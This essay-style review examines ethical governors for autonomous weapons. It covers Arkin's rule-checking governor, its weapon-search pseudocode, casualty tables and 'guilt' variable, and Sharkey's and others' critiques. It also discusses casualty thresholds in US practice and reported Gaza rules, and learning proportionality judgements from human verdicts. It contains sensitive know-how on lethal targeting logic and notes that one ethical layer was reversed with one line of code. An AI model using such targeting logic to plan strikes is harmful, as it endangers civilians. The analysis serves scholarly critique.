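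Before designing anything, Arkin's group surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the public. Of those who answered, 66% wanted a robot to meet higher ethical standards than a soldier, and 59% thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical. The typical respondent was a well-educated man in his twenties or thirties who already liked robots, so the survey is weak evidence of what other people think. The governor gives a robot a limited ability to refuse unethical orders.

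### From a proposed shot to a decision

Arkin's ethical governor is named after James Watt's governor, which kept a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's behaviour and the hardware that carries it out. It receives a proposed lethal action, such as bombing a convoy, and passes, alters or blocks it, but it doesn't look for targets itself. Formally, every lethal response *ρ* that the robot carries out must belong to the set of ethically permissible lethal responses. If a proposed *ρ* falls outside that set, the governor replaces it with a permissible response or with the null response ∅, which means holding fire.

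The check runs in this order:

1. The proposed action arrives, along with sensor data, the mission's limits and any outside intelligence.
2. The software turns this information into logical assertions, such as "target is within the kill zone" (the area where the mission's orders allow attacks), and posts them in a shared memory.
3. It compares the assertions with a list of prohibitions. If even one prohibition applies, it blocks the action and reports which one.
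4. It then looks for an obligation to fire, such as "enemy convoys must be engaged". If no obligation applies, the robot holds its fire.
5. A collateral damage estimator searches for a weapon and a release position that would do an acceptable amount of harm.
6. A final component lets the action through in its altered form, or suppresses it.

Each prohibition or obligation is stored as a record with a logical condition, a description that people can read, the legal source of the rule and a switch that turns it on or off. For example, the prohibition that protects cultural property applies when the robot has identified a target close to a cultural landmark. Rules from the law of war stay in long-term memory, and changing them requires two keys. Rules for a single mission go into short-term memory.

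The robot's perception software must also assign a degree of certainty to each identification, and people set the required level before the mission. If the certainty that a target is an enemy falls below that level, the robot can't attack, though it may manoeuvre for a better look. If an identified enemy has surrendered or is wounded, the governor reclassifies him as a non-combatant and notifies friendly forces to take him prisoner.

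A single prohibition overrides any number of obligations, so the governor has the absolute rules that a code for the use of force needs. However, it has no category for an attack that is allowed but not required. If the robot's orders require an attack and the attack passes every check, the robot fires, with no option to spare the target.

### The search for a weapon

Arkin's team gives each target a level of "military necessity" from 1 to 5. This level measures the target's importance, so it is closer to anticipated military advantage than to the rule of necessity. The estimator compares it with the expected "carnage", the team's word for the damage to buildings and the casualties among civilians, enemy soldiers and friendly forces.

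The algorithm starts with the most effective weapon. It tries every position from which that weapon would neutralise the target, discards any that would break a prohibition, and keeps the one with the least carnage. If that amount is acceptable for a target of this importance, the search ends. Otherwise it moves to the next most effective weapon and starts again. In slightly tidied form:

```
for each weapon, most effective first:
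    for each position that would neutralise the target:
        if the position breaks no prohibition:
            estimate the carnage
            remember the position with the least carnage
    if that carnage is acceptable for the target's necessity level:
        return this weapon and position
return "do not fire"
```

A table settles what is acceptable. Arkin's team made up its values for the demonstration:

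| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| 2 | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked | Blocked |
| 3 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 4 | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Blocked |
| 5 (highest) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The table is at least consistent, because a more important target never justifies less harm than a less important one. It also avoids measuring lives and military advantage in a common unit, since a person has already decided which levels of harm are acceptable for which levels of military advantage. But the algorithm needs a single figure for carnage to find the option with the least, so somebody must also decide how many damaged buildings count as much as one death.

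The estimator predicts the harm from the properties of each weapon. These sample figures, also hypothetical, are for an attack on a convoy of two to four vehicles:

| Weapon | Chance of neutralising the convoy | Radius for enemy casualties | Radius for civilian casualties | Radius for building damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
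| GBU-12 guided bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The software assumes that the bomb will kill enemies only if it lands fairly close to them, but may hurt civilians up to twice as far away. The larger civilian radius is presumably a margin of caution, since a blast that can hurt civilians at that distance can hurt soldiers there too.

### Soldiers at a funeral

The team tested the governor on a simulated drone that carried four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs. The drone flew a fixed route with permission to attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks inside two kill zones. The team set the rest of the software to attack every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to stop.

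In the first scenario, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner say in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems* that they based this loosely on a real event. The drone identifies them as soldiers with high confidence, and they are inside a kill zone. The controller proposes an attack. The governor blocks it because the target is close to the cemetery, which its database lists as a cultural landmark. It reports the reason so that the human commander can be informed.

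Proportionality plays no part in this result, because the check stops at the prohibitions. The governor protects the soldiers because of where they are standing, not because they are burying someone. If they held the same funeral in a field, that prohibition wouldn't apply. The governor would go on to the obligations and the weapon search, and would count any civilian mourners only as expected casualties.

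### A convoy and a taxi

In the second scenario, the drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack altogether, and the mission's orders require the drone to engage enemy convoys, so the governor begins its search with the GBU-12.

The governor rejects some release positions because they would put the hospital inside the area of building damage, and the law of war protects hospitals. It rejects others because they would damage the apartment building, which is too much harm for a target of this importance. Eventually it finds a position that damages neither building. No position rules out civilian casualties, and the chosen one may kill the people in the taxi. At this level of necessity the table allows a low level of collateral damage, so the governor lets the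 drone drop the bomb.

The team isn't consistent about that level. When it introduces the mission, it describes the necessity of attacking such targets as "relatively low" and assigns it level 2. In the convoy scenario it calls the necessity "moderate", which sounds more like level 3. The people in the taxi are at risk either way, because the table permits low collateral damage at both levels. But if the software classed damage to the apartment building as medium, level 2 would protect the residents and level 3 would not.

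Sparing a building also doesn't necessarily spare the people around it. In the sample figures, a bomb that lands 600 feet from the apartment building leaves its walls undamaged, but a pedestrian at the front door is well inside the 2,000-foot radius for civilian casualties. The team says casualties stay low at the chosen position. Whether they do seems to depend on the software's estimate of how many people are outdoors and on whether it counts the people indoors as safe.

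### Stopping at the first weapon that passes

The search doesn't necessarily find the least harmful weapon that would work. Once the best position for the bomb passes the test, the algorithm returns the bomb and never tests the Hellfire missile, whose radius for civilian casualties is only 20 feet. Oddly, if the commander had rated the convoy at level 1, the risk to the taxi would have ruled out the bomb, and the algorithm would have gone on to the missile. It might then have found a way to attack the convoy without hurting anyone in the taxi.

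In this example the bomb may still be the right choice, because a single Hellfire has only a 20% chance of success. Even firing all four would succeed only about 59% of the time, if each had an independent 20% chance. But suppose the target is one parked lorry, which a missile would destroy 85% of the time and a bomb 90% of the time. The algorithm would still start with the bomb and use it if the harm was acceptable, which breaks the rule of necessity for a small gain in reliability.

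It also falls short of Michael Walzer's principle of double intention, which the team says guides the algorithm. That principle requires attackers to try to minimize civilian casualties rather than merely tolerate them. The first line of the original pseudocode allows effectiveness to depend on the setting, so a designer could put small weapons first in a town. A better repair would be to test every weapon that meets a minimum chance of success and choose the one that does the least harm, though someone would have to set that minimum.

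The search also leaves out time. It covers weapons, firing patterns and positions, but not the option of firing five minutes later, when the taxi may have gone. The governor would recalculate if the taxi drove off, but it would let the robot fire as soon as it found an acceptable shot.

At level 5, the table sets no upper limit on civilian deaths. "High" is the last column, so it covers both ten deaths and ten thousand. A separate prohibition might still block the attack, for instance if the bomb would hit a hospital, but the proportionality check wouldn't. Under the legal rule, harm to civilians can be excessive however important the target is.

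People supply nearly all the values that decide these cases. They choose the necessity level, the boundaries between low, medium and high damage, the required certainty and the entries in the table. If the patrol robot used this table and classed four deaths as low, a person's choice of 1 or 2 as the launcher's necessity level could decide whether the robot was allowed to fire a missile that would kill everyone in the taxi. The demonstration therefore shows a computer applying someone's judgement about proportionality, which is much easier than making one. Relying on people for these values isn't a defect in itself, and many critics of autonomous weapons would want people to choose them.

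The original outline of the whole procedure also lacked an instruction for what to do if every option was excessive. The robot was to optimise proportionality and then, on the next line, engage the target. The team did write in their text that the governor would suppress such an attack, and Arkin and his colleagues included the missing branch in the version they published in 2012.

### Overrides and a variable called guilt

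A person can overrule the governor to stop the robot from shooting, which Arkin compares to pressing a big red button, or to go ahead with an attack that the governor has blocked. In the second case, the software displays its reasons for blocking the attack, two people have to sign off, and a message goes to military lawyers for review. Arkin hopes that this will discourage illegal attacks.

Another component, the ethical adaptor, responds to attacks that go worse than expected. After each attack, the robot compares the governor's forecast with the damage that it observes or people report. If the damage is significantly worse than forecast, the adaptor increases a number called guilt. As guilt rises, the adaptor switches off weapons, starting with the most destructive. When guilt reaches a maximum set by people, the adaptor switches off all remaining weapons, and the robot can only do jobs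 such as reconnaissance until somebody has reviewed the mission.

In the team's example, a robotic helicopter bombs an enemy unit after forecasting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that two civilians are dead, and the robot detects a badly damaged building nearby. The calculation is:

guilt = 0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 57.75

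The terms in brackets stand for friendly casualties, civilian casualties, civilian casualties beyond the permitted level, and building damage beyond the permitted level. (Zero times infinity is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but the team treats it as zero.) The multiplier of 0.75 reflects the importance of the mission. It is lower for more important missions, so the same mistake produces less guilt when the commander cares more about the result.

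Arkin and colleagues say these weights are arbitrary placeholders, but the weights still show what the component responds to. A single friendly casualty would disable every weapon at once. A civilian death within the permitted level adds only 0.75, so with a maximum of 100, the robot could cause 133 such deaths before the next one locked its last weapon. This makes some sense for a device meant to catch bad forecasts, but it has little to do with how guilty a person would feel after killing 133 civilians, whether or not the deaths were expected.

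### Sharkey's criticisms and Arkin's replies

Noel Sharkey's main technical objection is that the governor depends on information that no robot could reliably supply. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), he calls it a "back-end system", meaning that it relies on other software, much of it not yet developed, to identify what is in front of the robot. The governor can't itself distinguish a wounded soldier from a baby. Arkin and his colleagues concede that accurate target recognition was beyond the state of the art in most situations when they wrote. They believe that more sensors, faster processing and data from many viewpoints will eventually let robots do better than people.

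Arkin's other reply is to limit the robot's job. He told Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, that nobody can capture all the laws of war in software, so the system should be used only in narrow situations, such as clearing a building or countering snipers. He would also keep it to high-intensity wars between states and out of counter-insurgency, where it is harder to tell fighters from civilians. These limits would help the robot identify the target, but they help less with proportionality, because it still has to find the bystanders. In the simulation the taxi was clearly identified. If a real robot's camera missed it, the estimator would count no deaths there, and the system could approve the wrong attack even if every later step worked correctly.

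Sharkey also divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is choosing and aiming a weapon to reduce collateral damage, and he notes that the US military already had software for this, called Bugsplat. Near a school with 200 children, such software might reduce the number killed to 50. The hard problem is deciding whether to attack at all if 50 children will die. Sharkey thinks only an accountable, experienced human commander who understands the situation should make that decision.

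The governor's weapon search addresses the easy problem. Its table contains an answer to the hard one, but the people who filled in the table supplied that answer. Arkin confirmed to Weng that a human being assigns the target's military necessity, so the two men are closer on this point than they seem. They disagree about whether a person can make the decision in advance for a whole category of targets or has to make it with a particular school in view.

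The prototype had an inference engine, a logic interpreter written in the programming language Lisp that worked out whether the rules applied to the assertions it received, so Sharkey goes too far in saying that the system has none. The better objection is that the prototype had none of the common sense that Sharkey thinks a robot would need to interpret a battlefield.

Winfield, Michael and colleagues, in *Machine Ethics*, credit Arkin with the earliest proposal for a practical ethical governor but note that he didn't test it on real robots. Arkin doesn't dispute this. He replies that he was trying to prove a concept, never intended to field the system and never claimed that it was the best approach. Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes the 2007 report in which Arkin called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The simulations show that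 the software followed its rules in the scenarios that the team wrote for it, but they can't show how often it would be wrong in a real town.

Finally, Sharkey objects to Arkin's vocabulary. He borrows the computer scientist Drew McDermott's term "wishful mnemonics", meaning labels that describe what programmers hope a program does. Sharkey imagines a care-home owner who turns down the heating to save money, until the law forces him to install a thermostat fixed at a safe temperature. Nobody would call the thermostat ethical. He says that Arkin's guilt variable works in much the same way, cutting off the weapons when its value gets too high, and that "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. He worries that officials who hear about guilt and compassion will believe that engineers are about to solve the moral problems of autonomous killing. He also quotes a US defence advisory report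 that criticises treating unmanned systems as if they could reason about morality, because this distracts from designing proper rules of engagement.

Arkin and his colleagues warn that the guilt variable doesn't mean the robot feels anything. But they contend that a robot that strictly follows the laws of war shows compassion for civilians and the wounded. Sharkey answers that his refrigerator would then be compassionate because it has never stopped his children from taking food. He is right about compassion, but the word "ethical" is easier to defend because the governor, unlike a thermostat, represents rules and relevant facts and works out what follows from them. That arguably makes it an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, though with a very small repertoire.

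Winfield and colleagues offer a different defence against the charge that such machines are only "safety plus". When you stop a distracted child from walking into a hole, your intention makes the act ethical as well as safe. Robots have no intentions, they say, but an ethical robot embodies the good intentions of its designers. This defence is too broad. It would make the thermostat ethical too, since the thermostat embodies the good intentions of whoever required the owner to install it.

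### A mediator for Parkinson's patients

The military project ended around 2010. Arkin told Communications of the ACM that researchers get little or no feedback on this kind of work after they submit it. The magazine couldn't say whether the Defense Department would ever use the design.

Arkin applied the ethical architecture he had developed for the military to health care. People with Parkinson's disease can lose control of their facial muscles, so a caregiver may mistake a blank face for indifference, and the relationship suffers. *Ameliorating Patient-Caregiver Stigma in Early-Stage Parkinson's Disease using Robot co-Mediators* describes a five-year project to have a robot watch for such misunderstandings, using this architecture.

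In *An Intervening Ethical Governor for a Robot Mediator in Patient-Caregiver Relationships*, Shim and Arkin adapted the military governor, which only had to give or withhold permission to fire. The mediator has to act when a conversation goes wrong, so they replaced the constraints with if-then rules that each trigger a response. Drawing on clinical manuals, they wrote four prohibitions (against yelling, foul language, interrupting and long silences) and two obligations (to stay until the session ends and to keep everyone safe).

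To apply the rule against yelling, the robot measures the patient's average loudness in the first few minutes. If the patient's voice then stays above that average by a set margin for long enough, the robot turns its head to the patient and might say, "Let's calm down now." If several rules apply at once, the robot follows an order of priority that experts set, with safety first. It also records responses that didn't work so it can avoid repeating them.

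An occupational therapy expert who reviewed the rules warned that the robot's responses must not blame patients. The warning was apt because every rule except the safety rule monitors the patient's behaviour, not the caregiver's. The team later put the governor on a humanoid robot. Shim reports in *Intervening Ethical Governor* that the team showed recordings of the robot's interventions to people aged 60 or older and asked whether the responses were appropriate. In 2017 Arkin still hoped to run tests with Parkinson's patients in the last year of the grant.

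The health-care version kept the governor's rule-checking but not the collateral damage estimator or its table. A ranking of rules was enough for a therapy session. The work is therefore some evidence that engineers can reuse the governor's general design, but not that its method for proportionality works.

### Later governors

Other researchers have kept the idea of a separate check between choosing an action and carrying it out. *An architecture for ethical robots* (2016) introduces the ethical layer as a governor that evaluates behaviour before the robot executes it. Vanderelst and Winfield later reversed the layer's effect with one line of code. Selmer Bringsjord's group built a robot that guards a prisoner of war and must either hit back or refrain when the prisoner attacks it. Its rules are written in a formal logic of what is forbidden, permitted and obligatory, so engineers can verify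 them mathematically, according to Winfield and colleagues.

Recent designs often add machine learning, which Arkin had deliberately kept out of the military version. He feared that a robot that learned in the field might start to generalise about whom to attack. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, put a small language model in charge of checking tasks for a robot arm. The model reads a description of the task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. A formula combines this with two measures of how the model's probabilities are spread:

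risk = 0.6 × probability of being unsafe + 0.2 × uncertainty + 0.2 × variance

If the risk reaches a preset threshold, the arm moves to a safe pose instead of doing the task. As in Arkin's design, people choose the weights and the threshold.

The model classified about 73% of its test cases correctly. It missed about a third of the cases that people had labelled ethically unacceptable (419 of 1,285). Its errors on new cases also grew as training went on, a sign that it was memorising the examples. The robot-arm tasks existed only in simulation, and the model judged the wording of a task rather than what was near the arm. A filter that misses a third of the cases it should catch isn't conservative, though Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut call the system a conservative safety filter. On a weapon it would be much worse than Arkin's fixed list of prohibitions, at least where the list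 covers the case.

In two other works from 2026, software enforces ethics while a machine is running. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) starts from written social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural rules. It represents the machine's possible states as a space, and the software steers the machine towards the regions where it follows the rules.

*Mechanical Conscience* (2026) traces its approach to Arkin but argues that governors judge only single actions or short plans. It instead tracks behaviour over time and adds up deviations into a running total that it calls mechanical guilt. This total could detect a robot whose many attacks are each acceptable but together do a great deal of harm, which Arkin's table can't do. However, the running total is less new than the paper suggests, since Arkin's guilt variable also accumulated over a whole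 mission.

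## Limits set in advance by people and judgements learned from examples

Arkin's governor could determine whether a shot was proportionate only because people had already filled in its table of acceptable harm. Maciek Zając's defence of autonomous weapons also relies on people making the judgement in advance. He thinks software can't judge whether harm is excessive, but concludes that people can do so beforehand often enough for autonomous weapons to perform most of the key tasks in a conventional war. Another approach is to have the software learn to judge from examples of human verdicts.

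### Weapons that fight only where there are no civilians

An attack needs a proportionality judgement only if it could harm civilians or their property and no precaution can remove the danger. Zając therefore first proposes that armies use autonomous weapons where civilians are absent. He lists most targets at sea, almost all targets in the air and, on land, those in deserts, jungles, polar regions and fortified zones. Commanders could also mark out an area and a period in which they expect no civilians. The weapon could cause trivial harm, such as a pothole in a country road, but would hold its fire if it predicted anything worse.

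An army can also risk a robot in ways it would never risk a soldier. A robot can wait for the enemy to shoot first or sacrifice itself to spare bystanders, so it may often be able to remove the danger to civilians where a soldier couldn't.

The legal scholar Daniele Amoroso thinks this restriction would make the weapons pointlessly expensive. Zając replies that the weapons could still transform war in the air and at sea, where military planners most want an advantage. The same machine could also work differently on different missions. For example, a fighter jet could carry a pilot for a complicated attack on ground targets and fly itself over an empty ocean.

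Zając is probably right that such weapons would be useful, but the restriction doesn't solve the problem. Somebody has to predict that an area will stay empty of civilians, and a fishing boat or a family fleeing across a desert may still enter it. The weapon then has to detect them, though it doesn't have to weigh their lives against anything. In the patrol robot's town, the rule would forbid the shot while the taxi stayed beside the launcher. If the launcher was about to hit a barracks, soldiers would die because of the rule, and their commander would want a less strict one.

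### Named targets that a commander judges beforehand

Zając's second proposal allows some civilian harm. A commander chooses a particular target, assesses the advantage of destroying it and sets a casualty threshold. A casualty threshold is a limit on expected civilian harm that people set in advance for a target or class of targets. When the weapon arrives, it estimates the harm and attacks only if the estimate is within the threshold. For instance, a colonel might allow two expected civilian deaths to destroy a railway bridge, and the weapon would turn back if it found a passenger train on the bridge.

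According to Zając, armies already treat pilots much the same way. A pilot often doesn't know why a bridge matters, so senior officers make the judgement and the pilot should call off the strike only if the harm would be extreme. In his view, replacing the pilot with a machine makes no moral difference, because both apply the commander's conditions. The machine's estimate of the harm may even be less biased, since a pilot who wants the strike to go ahead can understate the harm.

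The commander's judgement goes out of date. A rail link that supplies the enemy will probably matter just as much tomorrow, but a building at the centre of the enemy's defences may stop mattering within an hour. Each threshold therefore needs an expiry time, which software proposed in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) could enforce. They would attach machine-readable legal instruments to AI agents, which they take to include autonomous weapons, and the software would check the instruments whenever an agent acts. A mission plan could be written as one of these instruments. It would link the weapon to a responsible person, who could withdraw its authority, but Blycha and colleagues list defence use among the limits of their design.

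A weapon that has lost contact can't be told that its orders have been withdrawn. Zając compares it to a submarine crew that carries out old orders because no new ones can reach it. The comparison works for news that only headquarters has, but less well for things anyone could see at the target. If the soldiers guarding the bridge have put up white flags, a pilot can work out that the strike may have lost its purpose, but a weapon that checks only the number of expected deaths can't. Still, under this proposal a person has at least thought about the particular bridge, and would have thought about the particular launcher if the patrol robot worked this way.

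### Price tags for classes of targets

A weapon that searches for tanks will find some that no commander knew about. For these, Zając proposes a "price tag", a civilian casualty threshold for every target of a certain type in one sector of the front for a short period. Every few days, commanders would decide how many civilian lives a tank there is worth. He would use price tags only for military hardware such as tanks, artillery and air defences, in a war where each side is trying to wear down the other's forces.

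The value set for a tank in advance is based on the minimum advantage of destroying any working tank, which is that the enemy has one fewer. A particular tank may be worth more because it blocks an important road, but the weapon lacks this information and has to count the extra value as zero. It would therefore sometimes hold its fire when a human gunner would rightly shoot. Zając welcomes this because the added caution compensates for the missing information.

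The minimum doesn't hold for every tank. Destroying one gains almost nothing if the enemy is about to surrender, or if the crew has abandoned it with a broken engine. Zając says commanders must allow for the weapon's inability to recognise wrecks, and that soldiers making split-second decisions also shoot at wrecks by mistake. Allowing for this would presumably mean lowering the value assigned to a tank. Fewer people would then die beside wrecks, but their deaths would still gain the attackers almost nothing, as with the passengers who died for the launcher's spare parts.

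Price tags also matter less if the weapon has some contact with its commander. Zając suggests that even when the enemy is jamming most signals, the weapon might be able to send a short message with its estimate and wait for the commander to decide. A price tag is necessary only when the weapon cannot reach the commander or there is no time to wait for a decision.

### Wagner, Doswald-Beck and Amoroso on price tags

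The legal scholar Markus Wagner writes that nobody can determine in advance what destroying a radar installation will be worth at a particular moment. Zając agrees if Wagner means that nobody can do it outside the context of a particular war. But if nobody could do it even an hour ahead, he says, armed forces couldn't use artillery or torpedoes, which take time to reach their targets.

This comparison is weak because a shell reaches its target soon after a person has chosen what to hit, whereas a price tag may be several days old when the weapon finds a tank that no commander has seen. Zając's own proposal offers a better reply, since it requires the commander to know only the tank's minimum value, not the exact one. That answers Wagner's objection as long as the tank works and its army is still fighting.

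Louise Doswald-Beck, an international lawyer, objects that "it is impossible to state that a factory is worth x civilians". Zając accepts this if *x* must be a precise number such as 241. He thinks reasonable people can still agree that killing a hundred civilians to destroy a tank is excessive in nearly every case, and that killing one usually isn't. If they couldn't agree even on that, he says, nobody could apply the rule of proportionality.

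His reply justifies a low limit on civilian deaths better than a high one. If nearly everyone accepts one death for destroying a tank, commanders can set the limit at one. But agreement that one is acceptable and a hundred is too many doesn't help a commander justify fifteen, and commanders have reasons to want a higher number. Under Haque's rule that soldiers should make only clearly proportionate attacks, the limit would have to stay low. Setting a limit is also harder for a factory than for a tank, because a factory's value depends much more on what it makes and for whom, so factories are better suited to Zając's second proposal.

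Amoroso, citing Wagner and Doswald-Beck, thinks that assigning numerical values in advance would trivialise proportionality by turning it into counting. He adds that a diligent estimate must consider which kinds of civilians and buildings are at risk and how people will be affected later if, say, the water supply fails. He believes that some civilians' lives, such as children's, should count for more. Zając disagrees because he thinks ranking civilians is more likely to make the lower-ranked ones look like acceptable targets than to protect the others. He agrees that the kind of building matters but says military staffs have to value buildings beforehand anyway. A weapon with a good database can identify a water purification plant that a tank commander may not be able to tell from any other building.

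A limit with separate parts for different kinds of harm could meet most of Amoroso's concern about buildings. It could allow one expected death and damage to two empty houses but no damage to the water plant. It would still be crude, because it would treat losing a house the same on a night of heavy snow as on a night in June, although the loss is far more dangerous in the snow. A crude limit is less worrying when it errs on the side of caution, as Zając says his limits do.

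He also denies that following a formula that careful people wrote beforehand is inhuman. During the pandemic, he points out, few people would have wanted local doctors to hand out COVID vaccines by intuition. But health officials write such formulas on behalf of the people in the queue, whereas the civilians near the tank usually have no say in the limit, and the people who set it want the tank destroyed. This is not an argument for having no limit, but it is a reason to have somebody outside the chain of command check the number.

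### Casualty limits in American practice

American commanders have used a threshold called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, which is the number of expected civilian deaths at which a strike needs approval from higher up. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) reports two such values from Gregory McNeal's study of leaked documents and testimony. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the value was 30, and the Secretary of Defense or the President had to approve any strike that reached it. In Afghanistan in 2008, the value for urban strikes was reportedly 35, and strikes that reached it needed approval from as high as the Secretary of Defense.

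The collateral damage estimates used in these decisions tend to leave out secondary explosions and later effects such as power cuts. A strike forecast to kill 28 people might therefore avoid the higher review even though its full effects would kill more than 30.

A cut-off value determines when someone more senior than the commander on the spot must also judge whether a target justifies the expected civilian deaths. If the cut-off is 30, an attack expected to kill 29 civilians is not automatically lawful, because the commander must still make that judgement. A robot programmed to accept any number of deaths below 30 would have permission to attack at 29, and nobody would consider the case. American practice is therefore better evidence that armies can use numbers to trigger a human review than that numbers can replace one.

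People may also come to treat a numerical cut-off as permission, even when it isn't meant that way. *The erosion of humane judgement in targeting* argues that over-reliance on computational models can displace the judgement that proportionality requires, and may make civilian harm seem normal. An officer who knows that 30 expected civilian deaths require a call to Washington might start to see 20 as routine, though this is a plausible prediction rather than a measured effect. The Pentagon had dropped cut-off values from its doctrine by 2018.

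Soldiers can also bypass the rules. The New York Times reported that Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that carried out much of the air war against Islamic State in Syria, frequently sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians, according to people who had worked with it. A robot won't sidestep a threshold out of impatience or anger, which is an advantage, but its commanders might raise the threshold for those same reasons.

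### Reported limits in Gaza

The best-known recent account of casualty thresholds is a New York Times investigation of the war in Gaza, published in December 2024 and summarised in Reuters' *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*. After the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023, the Israeli military let mid-ranking officers order strikes on a wide range of military targets, putting up to 20 civilians at risk of death in each strike. Officers could, for example, attack rank-and-file militants at home among relatives and neighbours, instead of only when the militants were alone outside. The military also removed its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. On a few occasions, the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians.

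According to Ynet's *IDF changed rules of engagement shortly after October 7 attack, report claims*, which covers the same investigation, the order went out at 1 p.m. on the day of the attack. In earlier conflicts, the limit had usually been zero, sometimes five and rarely ten or more. From November 2023, the military tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians it could risk in attacks on low-level targets. The rules were still much more permissive than before the war, according to Reuters.

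The military told the newspaper that its rules had changed after 7 October but that it had fought lawfully throughout. Ynet reports that the military denied the allegations. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select or vet targets. That is an unusually large number of sources, but outsiders can't check the orders themselves.

If the account is right, a threshold can rise from around zero to 20 in an afternoon. Zając wants commanders to revise price tags every few days to reflect the current value of a tank, but this would also let them revise the tags in anger or fear. If the weapons were robots, the new number could reach all of them within minutes, without any pilot there who might find it shocking.

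A single limit for many kinds of target is also not a price tag in Zając's sense, because he would have commanders give a low-value target a low number. A limit of 20 lets an officer treat a rank-and-file militant like a much more important target.

The estimates of how many people were inside a building mattered as much as the limit. An officer who believed that 10 people were inside would have respected the limit of 20 even if there were 40. The military often made these estimates with what the newspaper called a "crude statistical model", which relied mainly on mobile phone use rather than long surveillance of a particular building. JTA's *IDF loosened rules of engagement after Oct. 7* also reports that the military struck targets with less intelligence than in previous conflicts.

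Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* notes that the newspaper used its count of 136 strikes that each killed at least 15 people to illustrate the effect of the looser rules. The count makes it likely that strikes became deadlier, but it can't establish how much the higher limit contributed, because the military was also dropping far more bombs and may often have estimated wrongly.

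### Fifty strikes within the limit

Removing a limit on the daily total may be at least as serious as raising the limit for each strike. Suppose an army sets a limit of one expected civilian death per tank and sends out a fleet of armed drones. They find 50 tanks, and the software estimates 0.6 expected deaths for each strike. Every strike is allowed because 0.6 is below 1, but the army should expect 50 × 0.6 = 30 civilian deaths in total.

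Those 30 deaths aren't necessarily excessive. If one death is acceptable for each tank, 30 deaths for 50 tanks may be more than acceptable, provided that the fiftieth tank is worth as much as the first. If the enemy's offensive collapses after the army has destroyed 20 tanks, the other 30 strikes gain much less but still account for 18 of the expected deaths. A limit of one death per tank will keep allowing those strikes unless someone updates it during the battle.

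Now suppose the software's population data are out of date everywhere, so it estimates only half the true number of expected deaths. Each strike really carries 1.2 expected deaths, which exceeds the limit, so with accurate estimates the drones wouldn't fire at all. But the software estimates 0.6 for each strike, so all 50 go ahead and the expected total is 60 deaths.

Human crews also make mistakes, but not all the same one. If 50 crews face the same tanks, and half estimate 0.6 deaths while half estimate 1.8, only the first group attacks. The 25 strikes that go ahead cause an expected total of 30 deaths. Every attack still exceeds the limit, but the expected total is half that of the fleet. Because the crews who guess too low are the ones who attack, even varied errors make a threshold weaker than it looks.

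An average can also obscure a small chance of many deaths. An estimate of 0.6 deaths may mean a 60% chance of killing one farmer, or a 1% chance of bringing down a block of flats with 60 people in it. A limit on the average does not distinguish between the two. Commanders could address this by adding a second limit, on the worst realistic outcome.

They could also limit the total number of expected deaths. If the army stopped for a review at 10, the drones could make 16 strikes (9.6 expected deaths) but not a seventeenth (10.2). The drones would have to share a running total, but enemy jamming, one of the main reasons to make them autonomous, could cut off contact. The army would therefore have to divide the total beforehand. If it allowed each of five drones two expected deaths, each would have to stop after three strikes (1.8).

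A limit on the total uses the same estimates, so it has the same error. If the estimates are half the true figure, the expected number of deaths from those 16 strikes is 19.2. But the review gives people a chance to notice the error. If 19 people are dead when the software predicted fewer than 10, the officers have good reason to suspect the software and ground the fleet. Arkin's guilt variable relies on the same kind of comparison, which works only if somebody finds out how many people died. That is often difficult behind enemy lines.

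### Learning the judgement from human verdicts

A limit set in advance leaves out most of what a thoughtful officer would notice, such as that a tank has no tracks and cannot move. Software might do better if it learned from officers' judgements. Arkin and the legal scholar Jeroen van den Boogaard both considered having weapons learn to imitate and extend human proportionality judgements. Zając notes that learning from human demonstrations and feedback has since worked well on other problems in robotics.

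The training cases would be short descriptions of possible attacks, each with a verdict. One invented case might describe a working launcher that shows no sign of firing and a stalled taxi with four people in it who would almost certainly die in the attack. No smaller weapon is available, and the enemy crew will move the launcher at nightfall. The verdict might be "excessive". Other versions would change one fact at a time, so that the taxi holds one person, for example, or the launcher is aiming at a barracks. From enough cases like these, the software could learn which facts change people's verdicts and by how much. The descriptions would have to leave out how many people actually died, or the software would learn to judge by results.

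Amoroso stresses that the quality and variety of its examples limit how good the software can be. Zając doubts that lawyers and ethicists could currently supply enough properly solved cases, and several reasons support his doubt. Armies often keep their targeting rules and estimation methods secret, and presumably most files on real strikes too. The file on an approved strike would also show only that a commander approved it, so software trained on such files would learn commanders' bias towards their own plans along with their good sense. Experts also often disagree about difficult cases, so somebody would have to decide whose verdict to use.

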